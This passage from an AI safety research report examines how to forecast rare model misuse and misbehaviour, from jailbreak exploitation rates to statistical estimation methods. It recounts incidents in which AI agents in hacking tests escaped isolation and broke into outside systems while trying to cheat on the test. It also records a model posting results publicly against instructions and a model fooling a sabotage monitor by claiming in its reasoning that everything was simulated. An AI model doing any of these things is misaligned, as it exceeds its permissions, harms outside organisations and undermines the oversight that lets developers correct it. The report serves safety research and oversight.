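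Most of the team's experiments concerned misuse. They had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and measured how likely four Anthropic models were to give a specific harmful answer. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of 10 of the truth 86% of the time. Over all combinations of sample sizes, the share was 72%. The average error was about fifty-fold, so some forecasts must have been very far off. Forecasts that are too low are worse for safety than ones that are too high. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

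A smaller experiment is closer to misbehaviour without an attacker. Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions, for example for a medical or sales assistant, and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one answer involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, against 0.12 for the simpler method. On questions where no test prompt had yet made the bad choice more likely than not, their error was 0.14, against 0.18 for the simpler method. The advantage is therefore modest in the cases where a developer needs a forecast. A model may also behave differently when it can act than when it answers multiple-choice questions.

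The forecast depends on the sample resembling real use. Jones and colleagues drew their test prompts and their "deployment" prompts from the same source, so they tested only the effect of scale. Real users change their habits when a model improves. The line is also fitted to ten points, so a different sample can give a noticeably different forecast, and the sample may be too small to show the true pattern at the extreme. Their longest forecasts covered about a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts. They did not test the ten-thousandfold increase needed to forecast a one-in-10-million failure from 1,000 prompts.

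Someone also has to name the behaviour in advance, because the method measures the probability of a particular bad outcome. Replay is better at finding new kinds of failure, and the replay audit would have caught calculator hacking before release. A provider could use replay to find failures and this method to estimate how often the rarest will occur.

### The July 2026 incidents

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an event that such forecasts should have covered. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. AI agents that should have been isolated got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and into some of OpenAI's own research systems. They were mainly trying to cheat on the test. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their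 own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers.

OpenAI says that after the break-in it created a test of how likely a model is to attack outside systems during this exercise. On 20 July, the day before it disclosed its part in the attack, it published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which reported that limited internal use of another model had produced failures that OpenAI's existing tests had missed. In one case, staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, the workplace chat service, but it also posted them on a public website.

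The logs contained warnings. An internal team saw agents using the internet without permission in late May, and a security alert on 27 June led staff to more suspicious activity, but they let the test continue. OpenAI later searched the records of a training run that had contributed to the main model involved and found that agents had probed their surroundings more and more often as training went on. These milder events were common enough to count, and a rising count would have justified forecasting a higher risk of a break-in, even if nobody could have estimated that risk precisely.

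The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the attack, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. A failure rate averaged over all 898 tasks would have hidden this difference. The agents also shared discoveries and persuaded each other to continue, so their failures were not independent.

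The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review found three incidents, spread over six runs, in which Claude got into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left a connection open. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed anything.

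In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident among runs the first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. The rate of such incidents depends heavily on the denominator used.

| Counted against | Runs with an incident | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in the first review | 6 of 141,006 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Transcripts in the wider search | 7 of about 481 million | 1 in 69 million |
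| Runs with an internet connection left open by mistake | 7 of an unknown number | Unknown |

The first two rates differ by a factor of nearly 3,000. The third is probably much higher than either, and it would be the most useful for predicting what happens when someone next makes the same mistake.

Anthropic later estimated something like that third rate by building simulated versions of the incidents. In a hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted area, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. Anthropic thinks these figures are probably too high, because the software running the exercise tried to provoke bad behaviour. It also doesn't know how often such conditions arise in real use, which it would need to know to predict how often these failures will happen there.

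Neither company appears to have had a numerical estimate for such an event beforehand. Anthropic says its pre-release tests did not predict the incidents because they had never included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Replay would probably have missed them too, because it regenerates a single reply, whereas Claude's runs involved 10 to 34 hours of work.

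The incidents are also a poor guide to ordinary use because they all happened in hacking tests that ran without the usual safeguards. OpenAI found that the chance of a model attacking outside systems in its new test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and controls. A model's failure rate therefore has to be estimated separately for each set-up.

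### Finding failures in the logs

Unlike with jailbreaks, a provider can calculate a rate of misbehaviour, because its logs contain both the failures and the successes. A model also generally has less reason than a criminal to disguise its conduct, and the provider can check a forecast within weeks. But rare failures are hard to pick out. The first stage of Anthropic's wide search flagged 9.2 million transcripts, and Claude then had to review them all to find four incidents.

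Monitoring software can be fooled. Anthropic tested a monitor meant to catch sabotage and found that it would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during its incident. The model claimed in its written reasoning that everything was simulated, which misled the monitor. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

A check after release does not remove this problem. Williams and colleagues used the same graders before and after, so any kind of misbehaviour the graders couldn't recognise would be missing from both the forecast and the outcome, and the two would still match. Looking for effects on people can catch such cases. OpenAI searches past conversations for users whose mood worsened, then has other models work out whether ChatGPT's conduct was the cause, though this won't find harm that the user never noticed.

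Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. In the replay study, GPT-5.2 classified 99% to 100% of conventional test runs as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. OpenAI says this awareness has already affected the results of some behavioural tests. The usual worry is that a model will behave better when it thinks it is being watched. The opposite seems to have happened in Anthropic's simulated exercises, since Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after stating that the environment was fake. A test can therefore give a misbehaviour rate that is too low or too high, and a forecaster may not know which.

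Finally, providers don't analyse all their traffic. The ChatGPT replay study left out business accounts, Temporary Chats, conversations with attachments, and software that uses OpenAI's models directly. An agent with access to a company's files can do more damage than a chatbot, so the missing traffic may matter out of proportion to its volume. In a separate experiment, Williams and colleagues replayed about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own employees, using another model to simulate the tools' responses. A model asked to tell real sessions from simulated ones did no better than chance, but the results cover only OpenAI's staff.

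Anyone can measure how often an open-weight model fails, but nobody knows how many requests people make to it, so even an accurate failure rate isn't enough to calculate the number of failures.

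## Statistical methods for estimating likelihood from few known cases

Outsiders who want to estimate how often people exploit jailbreaks and prompt injections have only a few dozen published cases. Doctors and ecologists have long estimated rates from incomplete records, and some of their methods could help. Each method fills a gap in the data with an assumption, and those assumptions are harder to defend when the people being counted are trying to hide.

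### How many techniques a check requires

Suppose a trained predictor gives each technique in a group a 2% chance of exploitation within 30 days. This is close to the monthly rate for software vulnerabilities. To check the forecast, someone has to wait 30 days and see whether attackers exploited about 2% of the group. The number of techniques needed is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ m²

Here p is the forecast, m is the margin of error, and 1.96 is the standard multiplier for 95% confidence. For a forecast of 2% and a margin of one percentage point, n is 3.84 × 0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 0.0001, or about 750. If the forecast is right, attackers will exploit about 15 of the 750.

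If attackers exploit 2% of techniques, the expected number exploited in a catalogue of 100 is two, and with so few cases a bad forecast can easily look accurate by chance. At that rate, there is a 13% chance that attackers will exploit none. If the true rate is 5%, there is still a 12% chance that they will exploit two or fewer. Seeing exactly two is compatible with any true rate from about 0.2% to 7%.

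Testing a predictor's high forecasts as well as its low ones requires even more cases. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, drew samples of different sizes from a large medical dataset to see how well each could test six published predictors. They recommend at least 100 cases in which the predicted event happened, and ideally 200. If 2% of techniques are exploited, that means testing the predictor on 5,000 to 10,000 techniques. Shen and colleagues found 131 groups of similar jailbreaks in a year of public sharing, and at that pace collecting 5,000 would take 38 years.

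A small test can make a good predictor look bad. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 tests of a perfectly calibrated predictor of deterioration in covid patients. Each test had 100 patients, about 43 of whom deteriorated. Across the tests, the apparent rate of deterioration ranged from 0% to about 30% among patients with a forecast of 5% or less, and from about 60% to 100% among those with a forecast of 90%. Riley and colleagues warn that rules such as requiring 100 events are only a starting point, since the number needed also depends on how widely the forecasts are spread.

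Forecasting the same techniques every month adds limited information, because a technique that criminals used in March is likely to be in use in April. Following a hundred techniques for a year gives 1,200 forecasts, but if lasting differences between techniques account for half of the variation in outcomes, these provide only as much information as about 185 independent forecasts.

### Exploitation that nobody detects

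These calculations assume that somebody notices every case. In practice,

share seen = share exploited × share of exploitation detected

A provider would see 2% of techniques exploited if attackers exploit 20% and it detects one in ten of those, or if attackers exploit 2% and it detects all of them. A larger sample of the same kind can't distinguish these two situations, because the provider would see 2% in both even with 100,000 techniques.

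False alarms add a second error. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, a paper on medical statistics, gives a formula that corrects for both:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of exploited techniques that the provider flags, and specificity is the share of unexploited ones that it does not flag. Suppose a provider flags 2.8% of all techniques. It catches 10% of the exploited ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others, perhaps because it mistakes researchers for criminals. The true exploitation rate is then (2.8% − 1%) ÷ (10% − 1%), or 20%. If the provider wrongly believes that it catches 20% of the exploited ones, the formula gives 9.5%. The correction therefore requires an accurate estimate of sensitivity, which has to come from another source.

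A provider could estimate its monitoring sensitivity by asking testers to run 50 realistic criminal sessions without warning the monitoring staff. If the monitors caught 20, sensitivity would be about 40%, give or take 14 points. The testers would have to behave like real criminals, though, and criminals who have learned to pass as ordinary customers are the hardest to imitate.

### What zero known cases can show

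When a drug trial records no cases of a side effect, researchers use the "rule of three" to estimate how common it could still be. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, if none of n patients had the side effect, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3 ÷ n. This is because the chance of seeing no cases at a true rate of p is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 0.05 when p is roughly 3 ÷ n.

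If nobody has exploited any of 100 techniques, the true rate is probably below 3%. If detection is imperfect, the limit rises to 3 ÷ (n × share detected), where n is the number of techniques.

| Share of exploitation detected | Upper limit after 0 cases in 100 techniques | After 0 cases in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3% | 0.3% |
| Half | 6% | 0.6% |
| One in ten | 30% | 3% |
| One in a hundred | No useful limit | 30% |

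*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, limits the rule to samples above 30. When a study reports that "no serious adverse effects were seen", the guide advises asking how thorough the detection was, how many patients the researchers studied, and for how long. A provider that announces no known misuse of a technique should have to answer the same questions.

None of the 57 case reports from Anthropic and OpenAI named a public jailbreak, but only 27 described any method. Zero out of 27 would give an upper limit of about 10.5% on the share of cases that used a public jailbreak if the companies had chosen the cases at random and recorded every public jailbreak they saw. They did neither, so the real share could be much higher.

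The 3% limit is also not an estimate of the true rate. Zero cases in 100 techniques is compatible with a true rate of 0.01% or 2%, and a forecaster who treated 3% as the likely rate would probably be far too pessimistic.

### Treating unconfirmed techniques as unknown

Prediction programs usually learn from examples marked "yes" or "no". For jailbreaks, as in the EPSS labels, "no" may mean only that nobody recorded any exploitation.

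Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, survey methods for data that contain some confirmed positives and no confirmed negatives. Medical records are a typical example, because many people with diabetes have no diagnosis. The simplest method has two steps. The program first learns to predict which techniques somebody will confirm as exploited, treating all the others as "no". The forecaster then divides each result by c, the share of exploited techniques that ever get confirmed:

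chance of exploitation = chance of confirmed exploitation ÷ c

If the program gives a technique a 1.5% chance of confirmed exploitation and c is 10%, the corrected chance is 15%.

This works if every exploited technique has the same chance, c, of being confirmed. The ranking is then correct even if c is unknown, so a provider would know what to fix first but not how urgent it was.

For jailbreaks, this assumption is almost certainly false. Suppose there are equal numbers of crude and subtle techniques, and attackers exploit 20% of each. The provider confirms half of the exploited crude techniques but only one in twenty of the exploited subtle ones, so it observes exploitation rates of 10% and 1%. Overall, it confirms 27.5% of exploited techniques, which is the value of c. Dividing by c gives estimates of 36% for crude techniques and 3.6% for subtle ones, when the true rate for both is 20%.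 The provider would then spend its time on the crude techniques, which it already detects well.

Bekker and Davis describe the general pattern, in which positive examples that resemble negative ones are often the least likely to be labeled. A jailbreak that splits a crime into ordinary-looking requests is designed to resemble legitimate use.

Software records have a similar bias. Suciu, Nelson and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Exploitability*, note that the security company Symantec's attack records would contain no Linux exploits, because its products did not cover Linux. They built a correction for such gaps, and their predictor worked almost as well when it lacked the evidence for 20% of exploits. For jailbreaks, the missing share could be several times larger.

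The estimate of c can't come from the same data, because a shortage of confirmed cases could mean either rare exploitation or poor detection. Bekker and Davis list several other ways to estimate c, and the most practical for jailbreaks is to find a set of techniques that attackers have definitely used. If police found 20 techniques on seized computers and the provider had already confirmed 5 of them, c would be about 25%. The criminals police catch may also be easier for the provider to catch, in which case 25% would be too high.

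Checking such a predictor is awkward as well. Its efficiency can't be calculated directly, since a flagged technique with no confirmed exploitation could be a false alarm or an undetected success. Bekker and Davis report a substitute that can at least compare two rules:

score = coverage² ÷ share of techniques flagged

A rule that flags 10% of techniques and includes 60% of the confirmed cases scores 3.6, which is better than the 2.1 for a rule that flags 30% and includes 80%. But with only 15 confirmed cases, the difference between 60% and 80% is three techniques.

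### Estimating a total from overlapping lists

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and seeing what share of a second catch carries the mark. Two providers could do the same with techniques. Suppose one provider lists 30 techniques that criminals used in the past year and another lists 20, with 6 on both lists. The second provider found 6 of the first one's 30, which suggests that it finds about one technique in five. Its 20 techniques are then about a fifth of the total:

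total ≈ 30 × 20 ÷ 6 = 100

The two lists contain 44 different techniques, so criminals would have used another 56 that neither provider noticed.

*Hepatitis A surveillance*, a study that compared two sets of records of the disease, uses a version of the formula that reduces bias in small samples. With these figures, it gives an estimate of 31 × 21 ÷ 7 − 1 = 92, with a 95% interval from 46 to 138. The providers may therefore have already found nearly everything, or they may have missed as much as two-thirds.

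The method assumes that a technique's presence on one list doesn't affect its chance of being on the other, but Anthropic and OpenAI already share tips. If tips raised the overlap from 6 to 12, the formula would give a total of 50 instead of 100, and the providers would seem to have found most of the techniques in use. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of similar studies, predicts the same error in French hospital records, because the doctors who enter a diagnosis often notify the other registers too. It recommends at least three sources, because researchers need an extra one to assess the dependence between the others.

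The estimate can also be too high. Some techniques work only on one company's model, and two analysts may file the same trick under different names. If this cut the overlap to 3, the estimate would double to 200. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a study of records of deaths at work in Norway, quotes a warning that nobody can directly test the assumptions and that breaking them may raise or lower the estimate.

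Even a sound estimate would cover only techniques that a provider could have seen, which excludes those that criminals use only on open-weight models. It would also show how many techniques are missing without identifying them. But it could supply the c that the earlier correction lacks. For example, 44 confirmed techniques out of an estimated 100 would make c 44%.

### Starting from expert judgement

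A forecaster with very few cases can start from an expert's opinion and adjust it as cases arrive. Bayesian updating does this by treating the opinion as if it were earlier data, which statisticians call a prior. Suppose an expert expects attackers to exploit 5% of techniques, and is as sure of this as if they had already watched 40 techniques and seen 2 exploited. A provider then follows 60 new techniques and sees 1 exploited. The new estimate is

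(2 + 1) ÷ (40 + 60) = 3%

A second expert is equally confident but expects 20%, or 8 out of 40. The same data lower that estimate to 9 ÷ 100, or 9%. The two estimates still differ by a factor of three, so the result depends mostly on which expert the provider asked. If 10 of 600 techniques had been exploited, the estimates would be 1.9% and 2.8%, and the choice of expert would hardly matter.

Poor detection slows this convergence. If the provider detects all exploitation and finds none among 60 techniques, the first expert's estimate falls from 5% to 2%. If it detects only one case in ten, finding none among 60 techniques is about as informative as finding none among 6 with full detection, and the estimate falls only to 4.3%. Experts may also make the same mistake, because most of them have read the same published case reports.

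*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), a study by the research organisation SaferAI, argues that early risk models must rely heavily on experts because AI misuse has too little history for other methods. It notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses expert estimates for the risks of nuclear power plants.

SaferAI's largest attempt is by Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They built nine models of different cyberattacks, each of which estimates yearly harm as

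attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited agreed to take part. For each quantity, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. They then discussed their answers and revised them. The experts covered only one of the nine models, on ransomware, which required 50 estimates from each of them. For the other eight, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts. A computer then drew thousands of random values from the ranges and multiplied them to produce a range for the total.

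The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance that an attack would succeed. The simulated experts' estimates of the chance of success were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The two groups' totals could differ more than tenfold. Murray and colleagues note that the greater disagreement about quantities may partly be an effect of the scale, since a probability can't exceed 100% but a number of attackers has no such limit. Even so, the number of attackers and how often they try measure attacker interest, which a forecaster of exploitation most needs to know. Because the four factors are multiplied, an expert whose estimate of each is twice too high ends up with a total sixteen times too high.

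Some individual answers were also odd. One expert's AI-assisted estimate was a third of the baseline without AI, and another gave the same answer however capable the AI was supposed to be. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, but argue that publishing them is worthwhile because it lets experts see exactly where they disagree. This is a good argument for the method, but it makes the results a starting point for research rather than a forecast.

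These models also leave out jailbreaks. They assume that attackers have unrestricted access to an AI of a given ability, so they estimate the risk if every safeguard fails.

### Adding safeguards to the model

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, do include safeguards. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a set level. Theirs concerns a hypothetical AI assistant and novices who want to cause large-scale harm:

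risk = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

The average depends on how long people are willing to keep trying, and safeguards lower it by using up some of that time. A red team measures how long it takes to get harmful requests past the safeguards, and the model adds this to the time a novice would otherwise need.

In an invented example, ten people a year attempt an attack that would cause $1 billion of damage. Eight give up after a month and two persist for six months. With an unprotected assistant, the chance of success is 0.5% after one month and 6% after six. The average across all ten people is 1.6%, so the expected harm is $160 million a year. If getting past the safeguards doubles the time each step takes, the persistent two get only as far in six months as they would have got in three, for a 2% chance, and the other eight have a 0.1% chance. The average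 falls to 0.48% and the expected harm to $48 million. If the expected harm without any assistant would be $30 million, the protected assistant adds $18 million.

Testers can measure the delay, but experts have to estimate the number of attempts and the damage. With 100 attempts a year instead of ten, every figure would be ten times as large. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and think an uncertain model is generally better than none.

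They also use the model to simulate the effects of releasing a universal jailbreak. With their example settings, risk takes three months to exceed the acceptable level, which leaves time for a developer that can respond within one month. The simulation assumes that the release doesn't change how many people attempt an attack, or when. This is a reasonable simplification for estimating how quickly a developer must act, but the main unknown in predicting exploitation is whether a new jailbreak attracts people who would otherwise not have tried.

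### Predicting something that happens sooner

Another way round the shortage of cases is to forecast a more common event that comes before exploitation:

chance of exploitation = chance of an attempt × chance that an attempt leads to exploitation

EPSS already does this by counting attempts. For jailbreaks, a provider could forecast whether anyone with a harmful purpose will try a newly published technique on its models within 30 days. If this happened to 30% of techniques, a catalogue of 100 would yield 30 events instead of two, and reaching the recommended 100 events would take about 330 techniques instead of 5,000.

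For software, Suciu and colleagues predicted an even earlier event, whether anybody would develop a fully working attack program for a vulnerability. They did not predict whether criminals would use it, because that depends on factors such as attackers' choices. Across 103,137 vulnerabilities, their method raised efficiency from 49% to 86% one month after disclosure.

Using an early event to predict a later one can mislead because the link between them may vary. Suppose a famous technique has a 95% chance of being attempted but, once attempted, only a 1% chance of being exploited, for an overall chance of about 1%. An obscure technique has a 20% chance of being attempted and, once attempted, a 40% chance of being exploited, for an overall chance of 8%. A provider that ranked them by their chance of being attempted would first fix the one less likely to be exploited. Software has examples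 of both strong and weak links. Suciu and colleagues describe a Windows flaw whose published demonstration code set off real attacks within two days, but they also found that using the existence of such code to predict working attack programs produces many false alarms.

Forecasting tournaments, which score participants on their probabilities once the outcomes are known, would also depend on frequent and visible outcomes. Suppose one participant gives every technique a 2% chance of being exploited, another gives 5%, and 2% is right. The first participant's average Brier score would be better by only 0.0009, and it would take about 335 settled questions to distinguish that lead from luck. Public questions would also have to rely on what companies announce. For example, the answer to "Will Anthropic report criminal use of this technique by June?" depends partly on what Anthropic chooses to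 publish.

Some researchers have had more success predicting which models are easy to jailbreak. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, collected answers from 82 models by 24 providers to the same 2,622 test prompts. They converted the answers into coordinates that placed models with similar answers close together, then predicted a new model's susceptibility from that of its neighbours. To find the most vulnerable quarter of models, they combined this prediction with the new model's own results on only 50 prompts. The resulting ranking had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.94, compared with about 0.25 for random guessing. Even answers to harmless questions provided much of the predictive information.

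The method works because the researchers can produce as many outcomes as they like by running the tests. Their main measure counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, whether or not it would help a criminal. The method could still help forecast exploitation, since attackers who are refused often move to a weaker model.

### The smallest system that could work

A useful system for pooled forecasts could be quite small. It would need a public list of techniques with permanent identifiers, providers that search their own logs for each technique every month, and a neutral body that adds up the results. Each provider would send a record of its results and keep the conversations private.

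| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Technique | JT-0412, request presented as a gap in a fictional manual |
| Month and model | March 2027, one named model |
| Does the technique still work on this model? | Yes, in 3 of 10 tests |
| Attempts by accounts with a harmful purpose? | Yes |
| Did any of those attempts succeed? | No |
| Share of planted test cases the provider caught | 40% |

The last row matters as much as the others because it lets the neutral body correct for poor detection. Providers would also have to report techniques that they looked for and did not find. Mell and Spring have asked companies for a software dataset with the same structure. It would give the date of each vulnerability's first observed exploitation, if any, and include many vulnerabilities that nobody has exploited.

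Searching the logs would be the most expensive part. Suppose a provider handles a billion conversations a month, and its software wrongly matches one in 100,000 to a technique. That is 10,000 false matches. If there were 200 real uses and the software caught 160, reviewers would have to read more than 60 conversations to find each real one. They could reduce the work by looking only at accounts that other safeguards had already flagged, but would then miss people those safeguards had not flagged.

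If 300 new techniques appeared each year and 30% of them were used in harmful attempts, the system would record 90 events a year and could begin to test forecasts of attempts in its second year. Testing forecasts of successful exploitation would take longer. If 15% of techniques were successfully exploited, the system would reach 100 cases in a little over two years, but at 2% it would need about 17 years. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the true one, and measuring it would be one of the system's most valuable results.

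### Proposals for central intake

Parts of this exist or have advocates. CNAS wants two US government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency (NSA), to run a permanent process for handling jailbreaks. They would collect reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, and test it on models across the industry. They would also meet providers monthly to discuss whether attackers or defenders were ahead.

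Barton-Cooper and Gleave prefer an independent clearinghouse. It would accept reports all year, grade them by one standard, notify every affected company at the same time, and publish statistics on the number and severity of each model's jailbreaks and how long they took to fix. As existing foundations, they point to the Frontier Model Forum members' agreement to share information and to FLARE-AI, which was released in July 2026 and passes reports to CERT/CC, a centre that has coordinated fixes for software flaws since 1988.

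Either proposal would help create the missing list of techniques, including those that nobody has exploited. Testing each technique on many models would also show where it works, which providers seldom publish about their own products. But both proposals start from what researchers report, and neither includes a request for providers to search their logs for criminal use. The clearinghouse's statistics would therefore show how many jailbreaks people found in a model, which is the denominator of the base rate, but not how many of them criminals used, which is the numerator. Adding a monthly yes or no from each provider on criminal use would be a modest extension, and it would improve prediction more than a better severity scale would.

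A government body could add secret intelligence about what hostile states are using, which a private clearinghouse would struggle to get. But a provider may hesitate to report criminal use to the government whose export controls took Fable 5 offline. The independent clearinghouse avoids much of this problem but can't make companies contribute.

### Privacy, rivalry and attackers who read the scores

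To report each month whether a technique was used, a provider has to search its customers' conversations. Many providers already do this for safety, so the new privacy risk comes mainly from what they share outside the company. A count of one use in a small country might identify someone. Statistical agencies often withhold small counts for this reason, but here nearly all the counts that matter would be small, so withholding them would remove the labels. Reporting only whether the technique was used anywhere in the world would reveal much less, and EPSS works with little more than that. The reports would still miss use by customers whose agreements stop the provider from keeping their data.

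Rivalry between companies distorts the counts of known cases by giving each company a reason to search less carefully. Suppose criminals use techniques successfully 50 times on one company's model and 200 times on another's. If the first company catches 80% of its cases and the second catches 10%, they report 40 and 20, and the safer company looks twice as bad. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add a legal reason to search less, citing scholars who warned that a company's records of its models' risks could later help people sue it for negligence.

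Publishing only industry totals would spare providers most of the embarrassment. At least three providers would have to contribute, because with two, each could subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's. The neutral body would still need each provider's figures and the right to run its own planted tests. Otherwise it could not tell whether a provider reported few flaws because its model was safe or because its search was careless.

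Attackers would also read any public score. This does little harm to EPSS, probably because organizations patch so slowly that even well-known vulnerabilities remain worth attacking. But the provider of a hosted model can block a technique for all users at once, so attackers would have reason to abandon techniques with high scores and could use low scores to find ones that providers were likely to neglect.

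A forecast can also look wrong because the provider acted on it. Suppose a predictor gives each of ten techniques a 50% chance of exploitation, the provider blocks all ten the same day, and attackers exploit none of them. If the forecasts were right and the provider had done nothing, the chance of seeing no exploitation would have been about one in a thousand, so anyone checking the record would conclude that the predictor was badly wrong. Counting refused attempts as well as successes avoids part of this problem, though attackers may stop trying once they learn about the block.

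Keeping the scores secret would stop attackers from reading them, but then nobody outside could check the predictor. As a compromise, forecasters could deposit their probabilities with the neutral body at the start of each month. Providers would see them immediately, and the public would see them with the outcomes six months later, when most of the techniques would no longer work on hosted models. The delay would help less with open-weight models, where the techniques would still work. For those, the body could publish only grouped results, for example that attackers tried 9 of the 80 techniques the predictor had given about a 10% chance. Outsiders could then judge the predictor's calibration without learning which techniques were on the list.
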